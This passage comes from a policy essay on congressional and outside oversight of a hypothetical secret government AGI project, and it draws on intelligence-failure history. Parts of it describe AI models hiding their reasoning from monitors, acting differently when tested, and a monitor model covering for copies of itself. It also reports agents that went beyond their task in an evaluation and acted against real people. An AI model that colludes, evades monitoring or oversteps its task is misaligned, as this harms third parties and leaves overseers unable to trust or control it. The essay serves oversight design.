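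White House officials consulted congressional leaders at the height of that dispute, on 10 March 2004. Alberto Gonzales, then the White House counsel, later said that the leaders had agreed the programme should continue. Several Democrats who attended denied this. Because the briefing was private and oral, the administration could later claim Congress's support, and there was no agreed record to settle the argument.

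### The Senate study of CIA detention

The CIA's detention programme followed a similar pattern at first. The agency told only the leaders of the intelligence committees about its interrogation methods until 6 September 2006, the day President Bush disclosed the programme to the public. The CIA's inspector general had reviewed the programme more than two years earlier.

In March 2009 the Senate Intelligence Committee voted 14 to 1 to investigate the CIA's detention and interrogation program. Its staff examined more than six million pages of cables, emails and other CIA records, and by December 2012 they had written a study of about 6,700 pages. They worked in a CIA-controlled building, on computers the agency provided, and the agency paid contractors to read every document before handing it over. The investigation cost about $40 million, mostly because of these arrangements.

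The original records were the study's great strength because they let staff compare what CIA officers had written at the time with what the agency later told the White House, the Justice Department and Congress. Staff found many of the agency's claims inaccurate. The study was seriously weakened because the Justice Department was considering criminal charges, so staff could not interview the officers involved, and Republicans withdrew from the work in 2009. The CIA accepted that it had managed the programme badly but disputed the finding that harsh methods had produced no unique intelligence.

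During the work, the staff found documents now known as the Panetta Review, in which CIA employees had summarised the same records. Dianne Feinstein, the committee's chairman, said the review supported some of the committee's findings that the CIA was officially disputing. In January 2014 CIA officers searched the committee's side of the computer network to learn how the staff had obtained the review. The agency's acting general counsel also asked the Justice Department to consider prosecuting the staff.

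Feinstein disclosed the search in a Senate speech in March. Brennan, by then the CIA director, denied that his agency had hacked the committee. In July the CIA's inspector general found that five agency employees had improperly accessed the committee's files, and Brennan apologised to Feinstein. A review board appointed by Brennan later recommended no discipline. The Justice Department prosecuted nobody on either side.

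The committee then spent months arguing with the White House and the CIA over what to black out in the summary. It published the roughly 500-page summary on 9 December 2014, weeks before Republicans took control of the Senate. The new chairman asked agencies to return their copies of the full study, which remains secret. The summary might never have been published if the argument had lasted another month.

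The study came too late to affect the programme, which had already ended when the committee voted to investigate. But in 2015 Congress limited all American interrogators to the methods in an Army manual, so a later president could not revive the programme by order alone. An AGI project could not wait nearly six years for such a correction.

### What useful access requires

Rockefeller's main problem was that he had no expert to ask. A committee overseeing an AGI project would need to employ perhaps five or ten engineers, with clearances the project could not revoke by itself. The law could delay any revocation until the committee's leaders from both parties had seen the reasons. That delay might let a spy on the staff keep access for a few more days, so the rule would need an emergency exception allowing immediate revocation, with the reasons due to the same leaders within 48 hours.

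The engineers would also need good tools. OpenAI argues that small teams with "paper-era methods" can't review systems that work at machine speed. A thousand copies of a model, each writing a page of logs a minute, would produce six million pages in just over four days. The Senate's staff took more than three years to work through about that many. AI tools could search such logs, but the committee should run them on its own computers, given what happened to the Senate's.

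A briefing gives members only the project's account of the evidence. Committee staff need the original, unedited test results, logs and safety cases, as the Senate's study of CIA detention shows. They should also receive dissents in the dissenters' own words. A senator in 2002 who relied on the briefings or the public paper could easily have missed who disagreed about Iraq's aluminum tubes and why.

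Congress usually learns about a secret programme when someone chooses to tell it, and an official under pressure has every reason to wait. Fixed triggers would remove some of that choice. For an AGI project, the law could require notice within two days when:

- an assessor estimates a risk above the project's limit
- anyone changes the limit or the definition of a serious failure
- the project deploys a new model internally or widens its permissions
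- a model takes significant action outside its instructions
- an assessor or board member loses her post or clearance

The joint committee's experience suggests adding a waiting period before deployment. The Supreme Court ended legislative vetoes in *INS v. Chadha* (1983), so a committee can no longer block an official's decision by itself. But Congress can still require officials by law to report a decision and wait before carrying it out. A ten-day wait, for example, could give members time to object, talk to the president or start moving a bill.

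These rights are of little use if only the majority can exercise them, because the majority may belong to the president's party. When a whistleblower's complaint about Gabbard was held up in 2025, the senior Democrats on the intelligence committees could do little more than write letters. A 1928 law offers a better precedent. It requires agencies to provide information when any seven members of the House oversight committee, or any five of its Senate counterpart, request it. House Democrats used it to seek records on Trump's lease of a Washington hotel, and in 2020 a federal appeals court let them sue. The Supreme Court agreed to review the case in 2023, but the Democrats dropped the suit and the Court vacated the appeals court's ruling, so it is unclear how far courts would enforce the law.

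A minority could use this right to harass the project with requests. Congress could limit it to documents that already exist and to a few urgent requests a year, and require at least a third of the committee to join each one.

### Proposals after the midterms

Several people have proposed a new committee on AI. In *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a guest post for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Marsh proposes a small joint select committee that would draw members from both houses and last two years. The committee would investigate what AI companies are doing and how the country should prepare for very fast progress. It could hold hearings, subpoena company leaders and discuss classified information, and would have its own expert staff. Marsh thinks existing committees are too large and overburdened, and that Congress is well placed to guard against concentrated power because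 its members differ in skills and values.

That last argument is especially relevant to a state project. Marsh warns that in a government-backed race with China, leaders could more easily claim that they needed exclusive access to models and that transparency would slow the country down. A two-year limit might also stop the committee from becoming as attached to the technology as the atomic energy committee did. But the committee could expire just as the project reached its most dangerous decisions, so Congress should at least have to vote on whether to renew it.

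In *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*, the think tank Center for American Progress bases its case on the threat from automated AI research, which it considers serious and urgent enough for Congress to act decisively. The director in the running case wants to use his model for this kind of research.

Senator Ben Ray Luján, a Democrat from New Mexico, also called in September for a bipartisan Senate select committee to help Congress keep pace with AI (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). On 7 December Slotkin (2026), a Democratic senator from Michigan, proposed a bipartisan committee of both houses with full power to legislate and oversee the industry, and cited nuclear energy in the 1940s as the model. If she means to copy the joint committee of that period closely, she will need to address what went wrong with it.

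Democrats won the midterm elections of November 2026 and will control the Senate from January. In a letter dated 19 November, Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado asked Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, the candidates for majority leader, to consider a select committee on AI with "the power and resources" to keep up (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026). He also suggested support for third-party evaluation and a possible ban on AI systems that improve themselves. Senate Democrats were still debating how to set up safeguards quickly, according to Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026).

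Hickenlooper also wrote that the committee would help position Democrats as the party Americans trust. This argument may persuade his colleagues, but it could make Republicans less willing to join and give the executive branch an excuse to share less information. He estimates in his letter that Democrats will likely have up to 56 seats, so they would still need at least four Republicans to overcome a filibuster against the resolution creating the committee.

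The Senate can create its own committee without the president's signature, so a new committee is probably the easiest proposal to carry out. A law requiring the Pentagon or the intelligence agencies to inform that committee would be much harder to pass. NPR's *Back in the majority, Democrats have plans for a long list* (2026) predicts investigations and subpoenas but little major legislation while Trump is president. The annual defence act may be the best way to pass such a requirement, because presidents rarely want to veto it. In December 2019, Trump signed the one that rescued JASON and restored the nuclear safety board's access.

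In *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) criticise Schumer for holding much of the Senate's work on AI in private in 2023. Their objection is strong for policy on commercial AI, but a committee overseeing classified models would have to hear most of its evidence in secret. It could still publish how many dissents it had received and whether the project had answered them.

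*A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (Baird, 2026) calls for a bipartisan commission of public officials and private experts, and cites the commissions that followed the Cold War and the attacks of 11 September. A commission might agree on good rules more quickly than a committee whose members are thinking about the next election. But it could not withhold funding, and it would normally disband before anyone had followed its advice. It would therefore be more useful for designing an oversight committee than for replacing one.

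### Britain's committee

Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee has nine members from both houses of Parliament. The prime minister nominates them, Parliament appoints them and they choose their own chair. Ministers can refuse to give the committee sensitive information. Before publication, the committee sends its reports to the prime minister, who can remove material that he or she believes would harm the agencies' work.

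These powers have hindered the committee's work. In 2018 it ended an inquiry into the mistreatment of detainees early because the government would not let it question the officers it needed to hear from. It gave Boris Johnson its report on Russian interference on 17 October 2019, but he did not clear it before the December election, and it was not published until July 2020. The same committee stayed silent in 2003 about the withdrawal of the MI6 report on Iraq.

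Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee has sometimes resisted the prime minister. In July 2020 its members chose Julian Lewis as chair over Boris Johnson's preferred candidate. Johnson expelled Lewis from the Conservative parliamentary party, but Lewis remained chair. Parliament can't easily use the budget to force the government to grant access, since the government normally controls the majority that votes the money. The law doesn't place the AI Security Institute under the committee's oversight, so if Britain built a national AGI project there, Parliament would have to extend the committee's remit.

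### Congress in the running case

Suppose the project is a Pentagon special access programme and the defence secretary has waived normal reporting. On day 2 the evaluator addresses her dissent record to the intelligence committees, but the security office says nobody there may read it. On day 7 the office shows the record to the senior minority member of the Senate Armed Services Committee, alone and in a secure room.

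She sees the 3% estimate and the 1% limit. An official assures her that a secret report on the model's internal workings has settled the matter. She can't consult an engineer, so she writes the director a letter much like Rockefeller's. The model goes into use on day 14, and the director can later say that he informed Congress.

Now suppose Congress has already passed a law with the triggers above and a ten-day wait that begins only when the committee's engineers have all the evidence. If the director sends them the missing logs and the secret report on day 5, he can deploy the model on day 15, one day late. If he holds the logs back until day 12, he has to wait until day 22.

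He cooperates. The engineers find that the method behind the secret report has been tested only on much smaller models. On day 8 the minority members request a closed hearing. On day 11 the committee questions the director and the evaluator together, and also hears from the board member whose clearance the project suspended on day 9. She can't enter the project's building, but the committee can still ask her why she voted no.

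The committee can't forbid the deployment. Its chairman can tell the president that the members won't approve the project's next budget unless the model is limited to writing testing tools until the reviewers catch all 100 planted changes. The president could still let the director go ahead on day 15, and the project would have enough money to last until 30 September.

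## How far the intelligence record applies to AI models

The running case assumes that the director of an AGI project would behave much as the leaders of intelligence agencies and weapons programmes have. Most of the evidence for that comes from intelligence work, where experts were judging a foreign state rather than a machine. The inference is that safeguards would succeed or fail in a secret AI project as they did in intelligence work. This could be wrong if the known cases are a poor sample, if historians have misread their causes, or if testing a model is too different from judging a foreign government.

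### A record made mostly of failures

Governments order inquiries after disasters but rarely to find out why an estimate was right. When a warning helps to stop an attack, intelligence agencies usually keep the details secret. The introduction to an interview with the political scientist Richard Betts in War Room, the US Army War College's online journal, states that successes such as thwarted attacks far outnumber failures, but outsiders can't check this because of that secrecy.

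A successful warning can look like a mistake because the predicted event never happens. Betts (1978), in *Analysis, War, and Decision*, cites the case of analysts who predict an attack that the enemy then cancels because it has lost the advantage of surprise.

Jervis (2010), in *Why Intelligence Fails*, warns that anyone who studies only failures can't test what caused them, because the supposed cause may be just as common among successes. For example, critics often blame a failure on analysts who agreed too readily, but Jervis suspects that analysts agree just as readily when they are right.

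Suppose an agency makes 200 important judgements and sends half of them to a challenge team, which cuts the rate of serious error in that half from 10% to 5%. The agency will make 15 serious errors, five of them in judgements the team reviewed. An inquiry into the 15 errors would report that the team had failed five times, but could not identify the five errors it prevented.

This bias makes all safeguards look weaker than they are, but it probably hides a larger share of the successes of internal ones. The Drell panel published most of its findings, whereas an analyst who quietly talks her director out of a bad idea leaves no record for historians. The case for outside checks is therefore a little weaker than the record suggests.

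Hindsight also makes ignored warnings look clearer than they were. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, a few Arab students with no obvious job prospects were learning to fly in the United States. Jervis argues that if the terrorists had used trucks full of chemicals instead, people would now be asking why nobody had noticed the Arabs at truck-driving schools. Similarly, if dissenters object to 100 decisions and are right about ten, inquiries will examine some of those ten and hardly any of the other 90. The WMD Commission called 20/20 hindsight "an occupational hazard" of such inquiries. The record is therefore much better evidence for writing dissents down, which does little harm when the dissenter is wrong, than for letting any single dissenter stop a project.

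Jervis distinguishes between an estimate that proves wrong and work that falls short of what people could reasonably have expected at the time. The British managers who overruled their experts because of a report they had not read would have been careless even if Iraq had had the weapons. Lessons from faults like this, which don't depend on whether the estimate was right, are the safest to apply to AI.

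### Betts's case against organisational cures

In a 1978 article subtitled "Why Intelligence Failures Are Inevitable", Betts argues that evidence is ambiguous, judgement is ambivalent and reforms decay. In many major failures, leaders had heard the correct estimate and dismissed it, so an agency could greatly improve its analysis and still fail. Leaders are also short of time. Betts recalls that even as a junior member of the National Security Council staff, he never had time to read all the analyses relevant to his work.

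He goes through the usual cures and finds that each is either impractical or creates a new problem:

| Cure | Main objection | How it might look in an AGI project |
|---|---|---|
| Assume the worst | It is expensive, and leaders stop listening when the worst keeps failing to happen | Evaluators treat every odd test result as a sign of deception |
| Let several agencies argue their case | Wrong arguments gain strength along with right ones, and leaders who aren't experts struggle to judge between experts | The board hears three risk estimates and chooses the most convenient |
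| Appoint a devil's advocate | The objections become a routine that nobody takes seriously | Every safety case contains a standard objection and a standard reply |
| Merge the agencies | Leaders get a clearer answer but fewer competing views | A single safety office issues one agreed number |

The 1973 surprise attack on Israel supports Betts's pessimism. In a footnote, he matches the reforms that Israelis proposed afterwards with their American equivalents, such as the Director of Central Intelligence and the State Department's intelligence bureau. The United States already had most of these, but its intelligence agencies also failed to predict the war.

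Betts held much the same view three decades later. According to the Federation of American Scientists (2007), he wrote that even the best intelligence systems "will have big failures" and that improving one part of a system damages others, so he recommended small changes. A review on the CIA's website of his 2007 book adds that he wanted policymakers to be realistic and accept an occasional disaster.

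Making small changes and tolerating an occasional disaster makes sense for an organisation that can learn from its mistakes, but much less sense for a project whose first serious mistake might be irreversible. The reforms that Betts criticises also mostly give leaders better advice, which they can still ignore. An intelligence agency can't forbid a war, but the officials who certify American submarines can withhold approval. If leaders often dismiss correct warnings, adding advisers inside or outside the project will do little good. An outside body whose approval the project needs would do more. Betts could fairly reply that such a body would decay too, since the Navy had to review its submarine programme after 21 years.

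### Pressure or honest error in Iraq

The safeguards a project needs depend on what caused the Iraq intelligence failure. If leaders distorted the estimate, a project should protect its assessors from leaders. If the analysts made an honest mistake, well-protected analysts might have made the same one, and a project would gain more from a second team with different assumptions.

The WMD Commission based its finding on political pressure largely on interviews with the analysts, who all denied that such pressure had changed their judgements. But the president's order did not authorise the commission to investigate how policymakers had used the intelligence. Some of the commission's evidence is also less reassuring than its conclusion. The CIA's ombudsman thought the Iraq analysts had been under more pressure than any others in the agency's history, though he meant the pressure to produce so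 much, for so long, for such senior readers. An Energy Department analyst denied that anyone had pressed the department to agree that Iraq was restarting its nuclear programme, but added that the department "did not want to come out before the war" and say otherwise.

After the invasion, two analysts at the CIA's weapons centre pressed their managers to correct the centre's errors, and the centre forced both out. A manager had accused one analyst of "making waves". In 2005 the Carnegie Endowment called their treatment the most damning evidence in the commission's report and said it contradicted the finding on pressure. Their treatment is good evidence that the centre punished dissent, but it can't explain an estimate from October 2002, because the analysts raised their doubts in 2003.

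Jervis began his study believing that political pressure was to blame for the mistaken estimate of Iraq's weapons, but he changed his mind. Many of the mistaken beliefs were older than the pressure, and he found that foreign intelligence services shared them, even in countries that opposed the war. Despite repeated challenges from the White House, the American agencies also kept denying that there was credible evidence of a working alliance between Saddam Hussein and al-Qaeda. Jervis thinks better analysis would have made the weapons estimate less certain without reversing it. He compares the evidence to a case strong enough to win a civil suit against Saddam but not to convict him in a criminal trial.

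The writer Thomas Powers disagreed with Robert Jervis in a 2010 exchange of letters in The New York Review of Books. Jervis conceded that there had been some "politicization late in the day", when analysts saw that war was inevitable. Powers answered that politicization matters most at that point. He also denied that foreign services had shared the American view, and pointed out that Germany had warned the CIA about "Curveball", the source of its claims about mobile biological weapons laboratories.

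Neither man's argument is complete. Powers maintains that the CIA almost always ends up doing what the president wants, which doesn't explain why it resisted him on al-Qaeda. Jervis relies on the agreement among foreign services, but the WMD Commission found that Western agencies had shared a lot of intelligence without revealing its sources, so several of them may have believed the same bad reports.

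Rovner (2008), in *Intelligence-Policy Relations and the Problem of Politicization*, blames both analysts' errors and political pressure. The analysts started with plausible but false assumptions. Once President Bush and Prime Minister Blair had publicly committed to a controversial policy, their governments pushed the agencies to sound more certain. In an interview, *Joshua Rovner on Iraq and the Politics of Intelligence*, he says this pressure turned worst-case scenarios into "most-likely estimates". After publishing firm conclusions, the agencies had little incentive to reconsider when United Nations inspectors returned to Iraq and found nothing. Rovner's account is probably the best of the three, because it explains both the analysts' long-standing suspicions and their growing certainty in 2002.

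Rovner found that the American and British governments politicised intelligence in much the same way, although American agencies work at some distance from policymakers and British intelligence officials work closely with theirs. He concludes that no reorganisation will solve the problem. But the comparison covers only two countries, allies that shared intelligence and planned the same war, and neither had given an outside body any power over the decision. It therefore mainly weakens the case for moving evaluators to another department, and leaves open whether a truly external check would work.

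Rovner also thinks leaders pressure intelligence agencies mainly to win public arguments, and he recommends more secrecy as a remedy. By that reasoning, the leaders of a secret AI project would have less reason to pressure their assessors, but they would still have to persuade a board, a president and a few members of Congress. If the project's rules require an evaluator's signature, the director also has a strong reason to press her for it, whereas he can ignore an estimate that is only advisory. An assessor who can stop a deployment therefore needs more protection from dismissal than one who only gives advice.

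### Testing the same model twice

Assessors can repeat tests on an AI model, whereas nobody in 2002 could rerun Saddam Hussein's decisions. Jervis observes that a leader's intentions may exist in only a few heads and can change quickly. A model's weights stay the same until someone changes them, so a project can save a copy, give it to three separate teams, and have a fourth repeat their tests a year later.

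Repeating a test can make some findings much firmer. If a model behaves well in 300 independent trials, testers can be about 95% confident that it misbehaves less than 1% of the time in that kind of trial. If an outside team ran 3,000 trials and saw no misbehavior, it could lower that figure to 0.1%, and the extra trials would mostly require computing time. This is a strong argument for outside checks, because the outsiders would not have to trust the builders, and other people could check the outsiders' work.

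The tests cover only the situations someone has thought to try. Most of the evaluator's 3% in the running case comes from doubt about situations nobody has tried, and repeating the same tests would not reduce that doubt. Models may also behave differently when tested. Intelligence agencies, too, had some physical evidence they could check repeatedly. Anyone with the measurements could compare Iraq's aluminium tubes with its rockets, but most agencies still reached the wrong conclusion.

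### An immature science

AI evaluators are still working out how to measure what they are looking for. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. At that rate, time horizons grow about tenfold in a year, so a test that is difficult in January may be far too easy by December. New tests are also expensive to build. To find out how long a task takes a person, METR has to pay someone to do it or estimate the time.

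More access does not always give assessors a clear answer. In METR's November assessment of Anthropic, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it.

Evaluators are also losing one of their best sources of evidence. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and monitors can read it. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in December that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and that they have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that help people oversee models are weakening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) adds that some are weakening faster than the institute expected.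 AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) acknowledges that many monitoring techniques are new and that researchers don't understand their limits well.

Experts also disagree about which safety research is worth doing. In August 2026 Baig, Joren and Benton published *TASTE*, a test of 92 pairs of safety research proposals in which experts had labeled the better proposal. They estimated that a human expert would match these labels 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. One outside expert's disagreement with the project is therefore fairly weak evidence that the project is wrong. Several experts would be more reliable. A majority of three would match the labels 87% of the time if each expert did so 77% of the time and they erred independently.

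This uncertainty makes any single reviewer's verdict less useful, but it also makes letting the builders decide alone riskier. Rovner finds that leaders manipulate intelligence on questions that allow several readings, since they have little to gain from disputing an obvious answer. Many questions in AI evaluation now allow several readings. On balance, the immature science is a reason to have several outside reviewers and to demand less certainty from each.

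### Less time, fewer experts and borrowed tools

A National Intelligence Estimate normally takes several months, and the agencies need at least one month to review a draft and agree on it. For the 2002 estimate on Iraq, they had three weeks. They held one long meeting instead of several rounds of discussion, and the joint committee of nuclear experts did not meet to discuss the tubes in the weeks beforehand. The WMD Commission concluded that the haste had not substantially changed the judgements. It also found that the rush was perhaps avoidable, because the CIA's congressional office had not passed on a related July request from the Senate.

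The director in the running case has given his assessors only two weeks, and an AGI project could set a similar deadline for every new model. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that rapid progress has outpaced several of developers' risk management practices, and that some risks now arise during a model's development. At the rate METR measured, models' time horizons would roughly triple during a six-month review like the Drell panel's. This speed is a reason to prefer embedded reviewers to one-off panels.

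The shortage of experts is mostly an argument against outside checks, because each new body would take people from the others, and two half-staffed teams might be worse than one good one. According to the Federation of American Scientists, one of Betts's paradoxes is that experts usually predict better than other people but may do worse in unusual situations. The arrival of AGI would be extremely unusual, so an outside team might benefit from a few engineers from other dangerous industries, as long as it still had enough AI specialists to run the tests.

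Assessors will probably need help from AI. Developers commonly use one frontier model to monitor another, but in a secret project the best model available might be the one being assessed. AI is also still poor at some of the judgement this work requires. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff asked models to design new evaluations and found none of the results useful. On the TASTE test, the best model matched the experts' labels only 60% of the time, and in a November rerun newer models scored near chance or below it. Models would be more useful for searching logs.

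Suppose the project's own model normally catches 90% of harmful actions by other copies of itself, but there is a 10% chance that it would cover for those copies and report none of their harmful actions. An older model from an outside developer catches only 60%.

| Monitor | Share of harmful actions caught, on average | Share caught if the project's model is covering up |
|---|---|---|
| Project's own model | 81% | 0% |
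| Older outside model | 60% | 60% |
| Both | 92% | 60% |

The figures are invented, and the last row assumes that the two models' misses are independent. They show why an outside tool can be worth using even when it is much weaker than the project's own.

### What independence costs

Leaks can expose a project's secrets and also make others less willing to share information with it. The WMD Commission found at least two cases in which foreign intelligence services had refused to identify their sources to the United States because they feared leaks. Those refusals made it harder to judge whether the reports were true. Allies might withhold information from an AGI project in the same way if one of its reviewers talked to the press.

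A rough calculation shows that outside reviewers would add little to the risk of insider theft. If one cleared person in 5,000 would steal a model's weights in a given year, a project with 2,000 staff would have a 33.0% chance of at least one thief that year, and adding 20 outside reviewers would raise it to 33.2%. A reviewer might do more damage than the average employee, however, because reviewers would see into several compartments.

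Outside testing can also cause accidents. In August 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute disclosed that AI agents had gone beyond their task during one of its cyber evaluations and taken sustained action against real people. The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute then tightened the agents' internet access, began monitoring tests in real time and reconsidered how it designs them. By 1 October it could resume most of its evaluation work. If a national project had needed the institute's approval during the pause, the project would have had to wait or ask for an exemption. This weakens the case for relying on a single outside evaluator, and a project should have a second one ready.

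Delay is the strongest objection to outside checks. Suppose a project's lead over a foreign rival is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 200 days. A ten-day review would erase that lead in 5% of cases, which may be an acceptable risk for avoiding a catastrophe. Ten such reviews, one after another, would erase it in half. Reviewers can shorten the delay by working while the model is still in training, so that only their last few tests hold up the decision. But if the rival is close, even a well-run outside check could do more harm than good. The decision therefore depends heavily on knowing how close the rival is, which makes the separate office that Hastings-Woodhouse wants to track foreign AI important.

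False alarms reduce an assessor's credibility. The Israeli command thought an attack was more likely in May 1973 than it did in October. No attack came, and Betts reports that the military's chief of staff, David Elazar, then found it harder to challenge the intelligence officers. He was right in October but could not persuade his colleagues.

Even a very good assessor would raise many false alarms. Suppose a project makes 50 deployments a year, two of which are dangerous. An assessor who catches 90% of the dangerous ones and wrongly objects to 10% of the safe ones will object between six and seven times a year on average, and only about 27% of her objections will be right. The project's leaders could easily conclude that she is too timid.

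Elazar could not go back and find out whether Egypt had nearly attacked in May, but an AI project can keep an unchanged copy of each model it holds back and study it for months. If the fault is real, the assessor can show it to the people who doubted her. If she finds nothing after a thorough search, she can adjust her threshold for holding a model back before the next decision.
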